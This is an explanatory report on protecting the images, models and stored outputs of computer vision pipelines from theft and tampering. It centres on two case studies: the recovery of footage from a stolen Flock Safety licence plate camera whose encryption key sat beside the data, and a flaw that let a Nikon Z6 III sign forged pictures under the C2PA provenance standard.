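# Security of computer vision data pipelines: protecting stored images and model outputs from theft and tampering

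## What a computer vision pipeline stores, sends and reveals

Computer vision is the branch of artificial intelligence that extracts information from images, such as the characters on a licence plate, a tumour in a scan or the identity of a person from their face. A working system is usually a chain of machines and people, called the vision pipeline, that runs from a camera through transmission, storage, labelling and training to a deployed model and the outputs it stores in a database. Securing the pipeline means protecting the data's confidentiality, so that the wrong people cannot read it, and its integrity, so that nobody can change it without authorisation. Either can fail without the other, as when a thief copies a million photographs and alters none. Between them, intruders and researchers have broken one or the other at nearly every point of the chain, from cameras to databases of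 faces.

### One photograph of a car

Licence plate readers are a convenient example because their makers have written a lot about them. Suppose a car drives past one.

Inside the camera, a sensor turns light into numbers and sends them as a raw frame over a short link to a processor. An attacker would have to tap the link to steal the frame, or feed the processor a different picture to tamper with it. Every later safeguard would then protect the false picture as if it were real. The MIPI Alliance, an industry body that writes standards for such links, has a specification that adds integrity protection to the image data and leaves encryption optional. It designed the scheme for cars, where a false frame endangers a driver more than a leaked one does. The alliance's *What's New in MIPI Security* describes a December 2025 companion standard that protects the commands controlling the sensor.

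The processor then saves the photograph on the camera, at least temporarily. Flock Safety (2019), an American company whose cameras photograph passing cars for police departments and neighbourhoods, stated in a security overview that it encrypts footage on the camera, on its way to the cloud and once stored there. Flock Safety's *Data Privacy and Access* (2019), which the company updated in 2026, adds that the device deletes each image after uploading it. These are the vendor's claims, not test results. If they are true, someone who steals the camera gets at most encrypted copies of the images it has not yet uploaded. Someone who opens the camera and puts it back might delete or replace those images.

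Flock's cameras upload photographs and have no public internet address, so an outsider cannot connect to them directly. The uploads still cross a network, where an eavesdropper might try to read each photograph and the accompanying location and time. An intruder who can interfere with the traffic could also replace a photograph, hold it back, or resend an old one.

In the cloud, the photograph joins an archive. A thief who steals the archive can learn where people sleep and which clinic they visit, while a single image reveals only that one car was on one street. Tampering with the archive alters evidence after the fact. How long the archive keeps pictures limits how much a thief can take. Flock's privacy page gives a default of thirty days, but Flock Safety's *How Does Flock Handle License Plate Data Deletion* gives seven. Contracts and local law set the actual period.

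People label the images that a model learns from, recording what each one shows. 404 Media's *Flock Uses Overseas Gig Workers to Build its Surveillance AI* reported that Flock had workers in the Philippines, hired through the freelancing site Upwork, review and classify footage from the United States. Reporters could see this because Flock had accidentally exposed its training materials and a panel that tracked the work. According to Futurism's summary, the jobs included transcribing plates and sorting vehicles by colour, make and model. The assets at this stage are the images and their labels. Labellers have to see the images unencrypted, so any labeller could leak them, however good the encryption is elsewhere. Someone could also tamper with the data without editing an image, by typing the wrong plate number for a genuine photograph.

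Training turns the labelled set into a model, which is a file of numbers. A thief can take either one. An attacker can also change the set so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants, which is called data poisoning. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) sorts attacks by their direction between data and model, and its scheme shows that each can compromise the other. Bad data spoils a model, and a model's answers may reveal whether a particular photograph was in the training set, even after the photograph is deleted from the archive.

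Some systems run the deployed model on the camera, while others run it in the cloud, as Flock Safety does with its plate-reading software. The assets at this stage are the working model and the code around it. A competitor who copies the model file avoids the cost of collecting data and training. An attacker who replaces the file, or the code that loads it, controls every later output.

A short text record remains at the end. A sample record in *JSON Plate Results*, Rekor's documentation for another plate reader, contains the plate "D2651BF", a guess that the plate comes from Missouri, and a confidence of 92.9. It also holds the coordinates of the plate's four corners in a frame 4,096 pixels wide, a cropped picture of the plate, the camera's number, and the time to the millisecond. Rekor's software may write fifty such records for one car that takes three seconds to drive past.

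Records like this are small and easy to search, which makes them valuable to a thief. EFF, a digital rights group, found that just 80 agencies in California collected more than 1.6 billion plate scans in 2022. A small change is also enough to falsify a record. Changing the camera number would place the car in another part of town. Flock Safety does not send low-confidence reads to its users, so an intruder who could lower the confidence score before that filter might hide the car without changing the plate number. The outputs therefore need as much protection as the photographs. In *AI Data Security* (2025), the US National Security Agency, the FBI and other agencies, including ones from Britain, Australia and New Zealand, recommend classifying an AI system's output at the same level as its input.

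### Encryption, and who holds the key

Encryption scrambles data with a secret number, called a key, so that only someone with the right key can unscramble it. Data can be encrypted at rest, meaning on a disk, or in transit, meaning while it crosses a network. The NSA recommends AES-256, a cipher with 256-bit keys, and recommends TLS, the protocol that protects ordinary web traffic, for networks.

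According to GCVE's *CVE-2024-38280* (2024), an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws, a communications box for Motorola Solutions' Vigilant licence plate readers stored its data in clear text. Anyone who removed the hard disk could read the data, including passwords and other credentials. CIRCL's copy of the entry, *CVE-2024-38280*, lists two fixes: full disk encryption on all devices shipped after 10 May 2024, and encryption of the criminal justice data on devices that could not support full disk encryption.

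Whether such a repair protects a stolen box depends on where the key is stored. A laptop's owner can type a password at start-up, but a camera on a pole has to restart by itself after a power cut. It therefore needs some way to get at its own key, and a thief who has the whole device may have the key as well. Designers can put the key in a tamper-resistant chip. Alternatively, they can use public-key encryption, in which a public key encrypts data and a private key decrypts it. A camera that holds only the cloud server's public key can encrypt each photograph (in practice, by encrypting the photograph with a fresh AES key and that AES key with the public key). Once the camera has wiped the original photograph and the AES key, it cannot recover the photograph.

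In the cloud, the same question applies to staff and suppliers. Flock Safety said in 2019 that it used "KMS based encryption, instead of AES", and that this limited access to the keys to a few employees. The contrast is muddled because AES is a cipher, while KMS is Amazon's service for storing keys and controlling their use, and KMS itself uses AES. Limiting access is sensible, though, because any account with permission to use the key can read the encrypted data, and so can anyone who steals that account's password.

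Encryption alone also does not always protect integrity, because some ciphers let an attacker change an image without being able to read it. These ciphers combine each bit of the data with a bit of a secret stream, giving 0 where the two agree and 1 where they differ. Suppose a bright pixel has the value 200, or 11001000 in binary, and the secret bits are 01101110. The encrypted pixel is then 10100110. An attacker who knows neither the pixel nor the secret bits flips the first bit, giving 00100110. The receiver decrypts this to 01001000, which is 72, a dark pixel. Modern protocols prevent this by attaching a check value that nobody can compute without the key, and the receiver rejects any message whose check value is wrong.

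### Fingerprints and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes completely if any bit of the file changes. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns the word "hello" into a string of 64 characters that starts 2cf24dba. "Hello", which differs by one bit, has a hash that starts 185f8db3. No known method can find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. Someone who records the hash of a photograph today can therefore check next year that the file is the same, as long as the recorded hash is safe. If the hash is stored in the same database as the photograph, an intruder who replaces the photograph can compute a new hash and replace that too.

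This sensitivity causes problems when people make legitimate changes to images. Resizing a photograph or saving it again as a JPEG changes its cryptographic hash, even though the picture looks the same. Perceptual hashes tolerate such changes. One simple type shrinks the picture to a grid of grey cells, nine wide and eight high, and records which cell is brighter in each neighbouring pair in a row, giving 64 bits. A resized copy will differ in at most a few bits, and software treats a small difference as a match.

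Perceptual hashes are useful for finding copies, but their tolerance makes them poor evidence that nobody has edited an image. In Rekor's sample frame, which is 4,096 by 2,160 pixels, each cell of that grid would cover about 455 by 270 pixels, while the whole plate is only about 220 pixels wide and 120 high. Changing a 1 to a 7 would barely alter a cell's average brightness, so all 64 bits would most likely stay the same. An attacker who knows the method can also adjust pixels until a copy stops matching or an unrelated picture starts to match.

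A digital signature protects against an intruder who replaces both a photograph and its hash. The signer computes the file's hash and combines it with a private key to produce the signature, which anyone with the matching public key can check. If camera 1234 signs its photographs, a person who edits one in the archive cannot make a new valid signature without the camera's private key. The checker must still know that the public key belongs to camera 1234 and not to the forger. A certificate authority, an organisation the checker already trusts, confirms this by signing a certificate that links the camera's name to its public key. The NSA also wants original training data to be signed, and each revision to be signed by the person responsible for it.

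A valid signature shows which key signed the file and that the file has not changed since. It does not show that the scene was real, and it does not expire on its own. In a replay attack, an attacker records a genuine signed message and sends it again later. This can work unless the message contains a time or a one-off number and the receiver checks it. *Motorola Solutions Vigilant License Plate Readers*, published by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, lists both a replay weakness and missing encryption among the flaws of the same communications box.

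### What a classifier learns and what it returns

A classifier is a model that assigns an image to one of a fixed set of classes. In the usual training method described by NIST (2025), the US standards institute, an algorithm receives labelled examples and adjusts the model to minimise a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are.

Suppose the classes are saloon, van and lorry. For one photograph the model computes three raw scores, say 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. To turn these into probabilities it raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

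p(saloon) = e^2.0 / (e^2.0 + e^1.0 + e^0.1) = 0.66

The van gets 0.24 and the lorry 0.10. A common loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the labelled class. If the label is "saloon", the loss is 0.42. The algorithm calculates which way to move each of the model's weights, its internal numbers, to reduce the loss. It moves each one slightly in that direction, then repeats the process with other photographs, often millions of times. If somebody has changed the label to "van", the loss is 1.42, and the same procedure pushes the weights towards the wrong answer because it has no way to detect a false label.

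Once deployed, the classifier may return only the label, "saloon", or the probability of every class. The probabilities also reveal the differences between the model's hidden scores. Here, the natural logarithm of 0.66/0.24 is about 1.0, which is the gap between the two classes' scores, and unrounded probabilities would give that gap exactly. Someone trying to copy the model therefore learns more from each set of probabilities than from a label alone.

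Some confidence scores are not probabilities of this kind. In Rekor's record, the reading D2651BF scores 92.9 and three alternative readings score roughly 80 each. Only one reading can be right, but the four scores add up to about 334, so they cannot be percentages divided among the candidates. Plate Recognizer, a competing product, returns separate scores for finding the plate and reading its text.

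### Attackers by access

*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) divides attackers into those with physical, remote and privileged access. NIST lists six attacker capabilities, but only for attacks that exploit machine learning, and leaves attacks on the underlying computers to ordinary cybersecurity. A pipeline faces both kinds of attack, and it helps to distinguish five types of access.

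Reading the Motorola disk required physical possession of the device. Encryption at rest can protect the data from someone who has the device, provided the key is not stored in it.

An attacker with access to the network can read or change its traffic. Matt Brown of Brown Fine Security bought a Motorola license plate reader on eBay and found that anyone who joined such a camera's private network could view its video and data. Many of the cameras were misconfigured and streamed to the open internet. 404 Media reports in *Researcher Turns Insecure License Plate Cameras Into Open Source Surveillance Tool* that a privacy advocate then wrote a program to read the plates from the exposed footage and enter them in a spreadsheet.

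Someone who steals an account can see and do whatever its owner could, and encryption doesn't stop them because the system decrypts the data for them as it would for the owner. Insiders already have this access. In *A Survey on Securing Image-Centric Edge Intelligence*, Tang, Hu and colleagues distinguish "honest-but-curious" participants, who follow the system's rules but pry into other people's data, from malicious ones, who falsify data. Accounts that can publish software are also a risk, because whoever controls them can alter code that many pipelines run.

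Influence over training data may be the hardest kind of access to judge. Gupta and Passerone hold that poisoning generally requires privileged access to a data or model pipeline. That fits a carmaker training on its own recordings much better than developers who gather images from the web. The NSA considers the poisoning of web-gathered collections a viable threat even from attackers with few resources.

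The ability to send queries is the lowest level of access an attacker can have, and any paying customer of an online vision service has it. It is enough to copy a model using its outputs and to make some attempts to learn about its training images.

It is also enough for some forms of evasion, in which an attacker alters the input so that an intact model misreads it, for instance by putting stickers on a stop sign. Evasion is a large, separate subject outside the scope of this report, which covers theft and alteration of the images, the model and the stored outputs. A driver who disguises a licence plate, for example, causes the system to misread it without altering any file in the pipeline.

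## Images copied from a stolen Flock Safety camera

Flock Safety's licence plate cameras are mounted on poles beside public roads, where anyone with a ladder and the right tools can take one. In 2026 a hacker collective called stegan0gram took one, copied almost everything in its storage and gave the files to journalists. 404 Media analysed the files with the magazine WIRED and published the findings on 16 September in *Hackers Stole Flock’s Camera Software* (Cox, 2026). Flock had told the public that encryption on the device protected its footage. The camera did encrypt the footage, but stored the key where the hackers could read it.

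### What the hackers got

Makers usually divide a device's storage into partitions, which the operating system treats as separate disks. This camera ran Android. According to Constantin (2026), in *Why just destroy them*, the hackers found several unencrypted partitions, and the one named "media" held a key that unlocked another area containing much of the camera's video and stills. According to SimeonOnSecurity's *50+ Critical Security Vulnerabilities Expose Nation’s Largest Private Surveillance Network*, a hostile review of Flock's products, the media partition was 18 gigabytes and held both the encrypted footage and its key. Much of the most sensitive storage stayed encrypted, and the hackers could not open it.

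TechSpot's *Hackers stole a Flock camera and found 27,321 video clips* (2026) reports that the recovered clips had no sound and a resolution of 1,024 by 768 pixels. Each lasted one or two seconds, so together they run for about 7.6 to 15 hours. The camera also took bursts of higher-resolution still photographs, then selected and cropped the useful ones before sending them to Flock over the mobile network.

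The hackers also recovered the software's activity logs. Slashdot's *Hackers Stole Flock's Camera Software* (2026) quotes the journalists' count from these logs, which cover about 21 days spread over several periods. In that time the camera recorded some 50,200 passing vehicles and produced 1.6 million images of them. It recorded 3,300 vehicles on a typical day and 4,454 on the busiest.

News outlets disagreed about what happened to those 1.6 million images. TechSpot's headline listed them among the things the hackers found, and Sinkewicz (2026), in *Former Secret Service cybercrime expert weighs in on privacy*, reported for Fox Business that the stolen camera had "yielded" them. The joint investigation supports a smaller claim. Cox wrote that, according to the logs, the camera "generated more than a million images", which means the journalists counted log entries rather than pictures. TechSpot's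 article makes the same distinction below its headline.

The size of the storage supports the same conclusion. If 18 gigabytes held 1.6 million images, each could take up only about 11 kilobytes, which is enough for a small crop of a number plate but far too little for a high-resolution photograph. The logs also contain more than 27,000 errors from attempts to save full-resolution images when the storage was full. The hackers certainly recovered some stills, since the key opened stills as well as video, but the only firm count of recovered footage is 27,321 clips.

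If the camera recorded one clip per vehicle, the 27,321 clips would amount to about eight typical days of traffic. Nearly all of them show vehicles. The journalists ran detection software on the clips and found people in 11, all riding motorcycles. They found no evidence of active face recognition. Lee (2026), in *Flock cameras are riddled with security vulnerabilities and hard-coded credentials*, used the logs to trace the camera to Wauwatosa, a suburb of Milwaukee, so anyone with the files can tell where the vehicles in the clips were.

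### A key beside the data

Encryption lets a designer protect a 32-byte AES-256 key instead of 18 gigabytes of video. If the key is stored on the same chip as the video, anyone who copies the chip gets both and can decrypt the video without breaking the cipher, however strong it is.

An engineer who was careful about the cipher could still arrive at this design, because the simplest way to let an unattended camera restart is to leave the key in a file that the software reads at start-up. Someone who obtains only the encrypted container, perhaps from a backup, can't read it. The owner can also make all the footage unreadable by destroying the key, which is quicker than overwriting 18 gigabytes. Neither feature protects the footage from someone who has the whole camera and a copy of everything in it.

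In a fact sheet written to answer its critics, Flock Safety states that all customer data its devices collect is "encrypted at rest, in transit, and while stored in the cloud". The footage on the stolen camera arguably met that description. A police department that wants to know whether a stolen camera will expose its footage also has to ask what a thief would need in order to use the decryption key.

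### Keeping the key from a thief

Devices usually protect the key with hardware. Many processors contain a secure area, and some devices have a separate security chip. This hardware holds a secret number that the manufacturer permanently sets at the factory and that ordinary software cannot read. When the camera first starts, it generates a random key for its footage, and the secure hardware encrypts, or "wraps", that key with the secret number. The camera saves only the wrapped key to its storage. At each later start, the hardware unwraps the key so the camera can read and write footage.

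A copy of the storage would then contain encrypted video and a wrapped key, both useless without that chip. If Flock had protected its footage this way, the hackers could not have opened the clips from their copy alone. Android phones commonly protect their main storage with a key tied to secure hardware, which may be why the hackers could not open part of this camera's storage.

But the hackers had the chip too, because they had the camera. If they could start the camera with their own software, they might get the hardware to unwrap the key. Verified boot is meant to prevent this. *Flock Security Testing 2026* (Castaldo, 2026) describes how each program that runs at start-up checks the digital signature of the next before handing over control. The first check has to come from code that nobody can change, normally built into the processor. That code checks the small program that starts the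 system, which checks the core of the operating system, which checks the rest. If an attacker has altered any of these programs, its signature will not match, and the device should not start, or at least should not release the key.

Checking the whole system partition at every start would be slow, as it held 1.5 gigabytes on this camera. Android instead uses a hash of each small block, then hashes of groups of those hashes, and so on up to a single hash that the maker signs. The device can then check each block when it reads it. An attacker who changes a block would have to change every hash above it, including the signed one, but can't produce a valid signature for the new value.

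Verified boot and hardware-held keys each fill a gap left by the other. Verified boot doesn't keep stored data secret, so if the key is in a readable file, a thief can remove the storage chip and read it with another machine, without starting the camera. A key held in hardware can't be copied this way, but tampered software could still use it unless verified boot stops that software from running. Even together, the two protections fail if the genuine, signed software has a flaw that lets an attacker take control after start-up. A device should also refuse old signed versions of its software, because a thief could otherwise install one with a known flaw.

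Flock could also have designed the camera to encrypt each clip so that only a private key on Flock's servers could open it, as in the public-key scheme for photographs described earlier. The camera needs readable frames for a few seconds to choose and crop the best of a burst, but it can do that work in memory that is erased when the power fails. The hackers would then have recovered 27,321 clips that neither they nor the camera could open. Even if they had restarted the camera and taken control of it, they could have watched only new footage, presumably of the place where they kept the camera.

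Of the designs considered here, this one suits the stolen camera best, because it does not depend on a chip resisting someone who has unlimited time with it. But the camera cannot re-examine old footage, and the private key on the server becomes a much more valuable target, since it can decrypt footage from every camera that uses the matching public key. The design also does not protect against someone who takes over a cloud administrator's account, as intruders did at the camera company Verkada. Anyone with the public key can encrypt a false picture, so the server still needs a signature to tell where a picture came from.

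Whatever the design, each camera should have its own secrets. A unique storage key would have prevented anyone from unlocking data on other cameras with the key from this one, though it would not have protected the footage on this camera. Each camera should also have its own credentials for logging in to its maker's servers, so that the company can cancel a stolen camera's login without disconnecting the rest.

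Lee, a security researcher who examined the published files, found a credential built into a software library that 19 of the 20 Flock apps on the camera share. A camera uses this credential in obtaining its own login details. Lee presumed that it would let someone obtain the login details of any Flock camera, but did not test this because connecting to Flock's servers without permission is illegal. The credential's presence in the files is easy to confirm, but how much access it would have given is unknown, since Flock's servers may make further checks. If Lee is right, cancelling the stolen camera's login would not fix the problem, and Flock would have to replace a secret that many cameras use.

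Flock also states in its fact sheet that "access to one does not provide access to any others". This may be true of the cameras' network connections, which do not link one camera to another. But if many cameras share a secret, anyone who reads it on one camera has it for all of them.

### How long images stay on the camera

Deleting images after a fixed time limits how many a thief can copy, even if every other protection fails. If images arrive at a steady rate, the number on the camera equals that rate multiplied by the time each image is kept. The logs record 50,200 vehicles and 1.6 million images over about 21 days, or roughly 100 vehicles and 3,200 images an hour. The following figures assume that this rate is constant day and night and that the camera saves every image it generates.

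| Camera deletes images after | Vehicles exposed | Images exposed |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 100 | 3,200 |
| One day | 2,400 | 76,000 |
| 21 days | 50,200 | 1.6 million |

Keeping data for one hour instead of 21 days removes 99.8 per cent of the exposure. The image counts are upper limits because the stolen camera often ran out of space and could not save every image. The typical day of 3,300 vehicles is well above the average of 2,400, probably because some of the logged periods covered only part of a day. Traffic also varies by hour. If a tenth of a typical day's traffic passed in the busiest hour, a theft at the end of that hour would expose data on 330 vehicles, while a theft at four in the morning might expose data on only a handful.

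A one-hour storage limit would have left perhaps one or two hundred clips on the stolen camera instead of 27,321. However, a camera that loses its mobile signal for an afternoon has to either delete photographs it has not yet sent or keep them past the limit. Encrypting the photographs to a server's public key makes keeping them less risky, because a thief gains little from the encrypted files.

Deletion also has to work when someone pulls the camera off its pole. A deletion timer stops when the camera loses power, leaving whatever footage was in storage. Flash memory also often retains the contents of a deleted file until the device reuses the space. One remedy is to encrypt each hour's footage with a separate key and destroy the key when that footage is due for deletion. This again requires secure hardware, because the device must store the keys somewhere it can reliably erase them.

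Flock had said for years that its cameras kept images only briefly. In May 2025, Flock Safety's *Gunshot Detection and License Plate Reader Security Alert* (2025) told customers that a person with physical access to a device "would still not be able to gain access to footage", because the device stored it for only a very limited time after sending it to the cloud. The recovered clips contradict the claim that footage was inaccessible, but they are weaker evidence against the claim about storage time. Flock may have been describing the stills that the camera uploads, while the short clips were kept under a different rule. The errors from full storage suggest that, at least at times, the camera was not deleting files as fast as it made them.

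Researchers quoted by SimeonOnSecurity had earlier found images more than seven days old on a Flock camera, including some taken inside the factory where it was made. If the camera deleted images only after uploading them and had never uploaded these, that would explain why they remained. An age limit would have deleted them whether or not they had been uploaded.

### Flock's replies and the later fix

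Jon Gaines, a security researcher, had been reporting problems with Flock's devices since early 2025. Constantin writes that Gaines took a plate reader apart and documented flaws that could give an attacker root access, meaning complete control of its software. In November 2025 Gaines published a white paper with 51 findings on Flock's cameras, audio detectors, apps and compute boxes, which process video from other cameras. According to SimeonOnSecurity, one compute box shipped with secure boot switched off. The site lists severity scores of 9.8 out of 10 for some of the flaws and about 2 for several others, though its headline uses the word "critical".

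Flock first responded in May 2025, acknowledging passwords built into the software, an open interface for engineers and code stored without encryption. The company called the flaws immaterial and unlikely to be exploited. It promised software updates and better factory settings, but said it had "not at this time determined a need to remediate devices currently deployed". Flock Safety (2025) replied to the white paper that November in *Response to Compiled Security Research on Flock Safety Devices*, arguing that exploiting the findings would require physical access and "intimate knowledge of internal device hardware". It said customers did not need to do anything.

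The need for physical access is a weaker objection for a camera on a public pole than for a server in a locked building, particularly when people across the United States have been tearing such cameras down. Stegan0gram had physical access, acquired the necessary knowledge, and said it was publishing its methods so that others could do the same. Flock is right that such an attack compromises one camera at a time. SimeonOnSecurity disputes that physical access was always necessary, citing several catalogued flaws whose severity ratings classify them as exploitable over a network. Have I Been Flocked's *Has Flock Been Hacked?*, a page by critics of the company, cites Gaines as reporting that Flock had not confirmed fixing any of the problems.

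In September 2026 Flock warned that removing or tampering with its cameras is illegal. It also said nobody had reported the group's findings through its disclosure process and that it lacked the detail to assess them. This may be true of stegan0gram's work, but Flock had known for more than a year that someone with physical possession of one of its cameras might be able to break into it.

There is no sign that the hackers reached Flock's cloud, where the company keeps most of its images. TechSpot notes that the investigation did not involve a remote breach, and Sinkewicz cites a former Secret Service cybercrime expert who says nobody breached the cloud network. The version of the story on FOX 35 Orlando's site, *Hackers took home a stolen Flock camera. What they found was massive* (2026), is more cautious, stating that the incident "does not appear" to have compromised the cloud network.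 The cautious wording is better because Lee found a shared credential and did not test it.

Six days after the 404 Media report, Flock announced a fix. Castaldo, its head of information security, wrote that the company had introduced Secure Boot, in the form of Android's verified boot, on its older plate readers. Before the fix, Castaldo said, people with stolen cameras could "access the limited number of images stored locally on the device", an outcome Flock had ruled out in May 2025. The work followed a test from January to March 2026 by Bishop Fox, a security firm that Flock paid to attack its products with full access to the source code. Castaldo reported 36 findings. Flock had fixed 24 of them, including every critical and high-severity one, and Bishop Fox had confirmed the fixes. These totals do not match the post's breakdown by severity, which adds up to 28 findings, 25 of them fixed.

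Flock decided not to replace the old operating system. Lee found that the stolen camera ran Android 8.1, which dates from 2017 and lost Google's support in 2021. Flock had built this copy in June 2025, but its security patches were labelled June 2018. Lee had no camera to test, but judged it "probably vulnerable" to two publicly known flaws that could give a program full control of such a device. Castaldo argues that new hardware is unnecessary because Flock's engineers can write patches for this version themselves, and says they have already sent out a hardened update. That is possible, and a maker can fix individual flaws without changing the date on the label, but customers have to rely on Flock's word about which of eight years' fixes the cameras have received.

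The stolen camera's software predates the Bishop Fox test, so it can't show how well the new protection works. Verified boot should stop a thief from starting an older camera with altered software. Castaldo's post does not mention moving the storage key into secure hardware. If the key is still in a readable file, someone who removes the storage chip and reads it directly could open the footage as stegan0gram did.

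## A Nikon camera that signed a forged photograph

Encryption can keep a thief from viewing a photograph, but it does not show which camera took it. Several makers now sell cameras that provide this evidence by digitally signing each photograph as they save it. Nikon added this feature to its Z6 III camera in August 2025. A week later, photographer Adam Horshack showed that the camera would sign a picture it had not taken. Before the end of September, he had made it sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. He did this without learning the camera's private key or breaking any cipher.

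### How a camera signs a photograph

Nikon followed a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Microsoft, Google and Sony. The standard defines a provenance manifest, a signed record attached to an image that identifies the device or program that made the image and lists later edits. The coalition publicly calls these records Content Credentials. The standard's text, *Content Credentials*, uses a camera as its main example.

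The camera first hashes the JPEG file it is about to save, skipping the space reserved for the manifest because a file cannot contain a hash of itself. It then writes statements, which C2PA calls assertions. One holds the hash of the file, and others hold details such as the camera's model and a thumbnail of the picture. The camera hashes each assertion, lists those hashes in a short document called the claim, and signs the claim with its private key. Finally, it embeds the assertions, claim, signature and its certificate in the reserved space.

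A forger who repaints part of the picture has to replace the file's hash in the assertion and then the assertion's own hash in the claim. The altered claim no longer matches the camera's signature.

The forger might instead sign the repainted picture with a different key and a home-made certificate. To catch this, the checker looks at who signed the certificate, then at who signed that authority's certificate, and so on until it reaches an authority on its trust list. C2PA maintains such a list. Under the standard, a manifest is "valid" if its contents and signature pass the checks, and "trusted" if its certificate also leads to a listed authority. With a home-made certificate, the forger could make a valid manifest but not a trusted one.

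### Two cameras and a lens cap

Nikon (2025) announced the feature on 27 August as part of version 2.00 of the Z6 III's firmware, the software built into the camera. To use it, owners had to request a certificate through Nikon's cloud service and load it onto the camera. Nikon promised that users could then "prove that a photo was taken with a Nikon camera". In a footnote, it excluded pictures edited in the camera, so it had evidently considered that some of the camera's functions produce something other than a plain photograph.

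It overlooked multiple exposure, a mode that blends two or more shots into one picture. The Z6 III lets the photographer choose a raw file on the memory card as the first shot. A raw file holds the sensor's measurements before the camera turns them into a finished picture. On 3 September, Nikon Rumors' *Major vulnerability in Nikon’s C2PA feature on the Z6 III* (2025) carried Horshack's own account of what he did with two Z6 III cameras, only one of which had signing enabled.

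PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* describes the steps. Horshack made a graphic reading "Hacked by Horshack!" and photographed it with the camera that could not sign. He moved the memory card to the signing camera and selected that raw file as the first exposure. He set the blending mode to "Light", which keeps the brighter of the two values at each point, and took the second exposure with the lens cap on. Because the second frame was black, the resulting JPEG showed only the picture from the other camera. The signing camera signed it, and the online checker of the Content Authenticity Initiative, a group founded by Adobe and others to promote provenance records, accepted it.

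This forgery was still a photograph of a graphic, taken with a real Nikon, but Horshack's next one did not use a photograph. In Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates*, he explains that he wrote a program to encode an ordinary image file in the compressed format of Nikon's raw files. Each cell of a camera's sensor measures only red, green or blue light, in a repeating pattern of one red, two green and one blue, and the camera calculates the missing colours later. The program therefore has to reduce a finished picture to one value per cell. Horshack then placed the data inside a genuine raw file from his second camera, and that file supplied the surrounding information that the signing camera required.

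He used a picture of a pug in a cockpit, made with Google's Gemini. The signed version came out in two tones because he had written only a crude colour conversion, which he blamed on lack of time. The odd colours might have made a viewer suspicious, but the checker examines hashes and signatures, and both were valid.

According to heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*, a raw file from any camera without C2PA would work. Horshack's tests support only a narrower claim, since both used raw files from another Z6 III. The difference hardly matters to a forger, who needs only one extra camera, or perhaps just one raw file from someone else's, to supply the container for any number of pictures.

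### Why the signature was valid

The camera computed the hash after blending the exposures, so the hash matched the JPEG. It signed with its real key, so the signature was valid too, and its certificate had come from Nikon's own service. The error came earlier, when the firmware treated the blended picture as the camera's own photograph. Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its special authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

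*Signing Right Away* (2025), a proposal for more secure cameras, explains that any signing program running as ordinary software can confirm only that it received certain pixels on a certain device, not that the sensor produced them. The paper proposes protecting the whole path from sensor to signature in hardware, using encryption that also detects changes. On a camera built this way, a raw file from a memory card would lack the sensor's authentication, so the signing hardware could reject it. The MIPI Alliance's integrity protection for car cameras covers one part of the same path.

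Moving only the private key into a secure chip would not have stopped Horshack. He did not need to copy the key, because Nikon's genuine firmware requested the signature for him.

The C2PA standard already treated an image with another superimposed on it as a composed asset, and let the manifest list the parts as "ingredients". A manifest that listed a raw file of unknown origin would have been accurate, and a checker could have warned viewers about that file.

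PetaPixel suggested two simpler repairs. The camera could reject unsigned raw files in multiple exposures, or it could leave all multiple exposures unsigned. The second is easier to get right, because the camera does not have to determine where a file came from, and news photographers would lose little. But a list of excluded functions protects only against the functions someone thought to include, and Nikon already had such a list. It would be safer for the firmware to sign only pictures that came directly from the sensor in a single exposure.

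### Withdrawing the certificates

Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service the next day, as PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) reported. The suspension stopped new users from getting certificates, but cameras that already had one could keep signing. A camera removed its certificate only when it next connected to Nikon's cloud, as PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* explains, so a forger could keep the certificate by keeping the camera offline.

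Later in September, Nikon emailed registered users that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued since the launch, and that the credentials on their existing pictures could no longer serve as proof of provenance. This affected honest photographers too, presumably because Nikon had no reliable way to separate their pictures from forgeries.

An issuer revokes a certificate by announcing that nobody should accept it any more. This does not change the picture's file, so the signature still matches. A checker has to learn about the revocation from somewhere else, usually by asking the issuer about that certificate through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). The January 2026 edition of the standard, C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), makes this query optional because it can reveal to an observer which image someone is checking. A checker that skips the query records a status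 code and goes on to the next step.

PetaPixel reports that the available checkers skipped the query by default, so some sites kept accepting the forgeries. When Horshack forced the query, his pictures failed the check. He then asked the developers of c2patool, an open-source checker, to make the query the default.

The problem persisted after the news coverage. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) ran one of Horshack's forgeries through two checkers that C2PA lists as conforming to its standard. Adobe's Inspect reported the signature as valid, and Verifieddit reported it as invalid. Neither mentioned the revocation, so Verifieddit may have reached the right answer for another reason. The study dates the revocation to November 2025, but PetaPixel had reported it in September, and Horshack had seen the forced check fail by then.

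The privacy concern is reasonable, because if every camera has its own certificate, the issuer can learn from the queries whose photographs people are examining. Golaszewski and colleagues point out that another method would reveal less, though C2PA forbids it. Under that method, the issuer would publish a list of all revoked certificates, and each checker would download the whole list and search it privately. The issuer would learn that somebody fetched the list, but not which picture they were checking.

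There is no sign that anyone used the flaw to deceive the public. In a commentary, heise online's *Photo news* judged the damage probably minor, because few people were using the system yet and the extent of the problem took weeks to become known.

### What a time stamp can and cannot settle

Certificates also expire, which would be a problem for a photograph that a court or an archive needs years later. C2PA addresses this with a trusted time stamp. The signer sends a hash to a time-stamping authority, which adds the current time, signs the two together and returns them. A verifier can then check whether the certificate was valid at that time instead of today.

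Without a timestamp, a signed photograph fails verification once its certificate expires. Golaszewski and colleagues describe an image from a trial by Arizona's Secretary of State that passed in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed. They attribute such failures partly to expired certificates. This matters for election records, some of which must be kept for 22 months in the United States.

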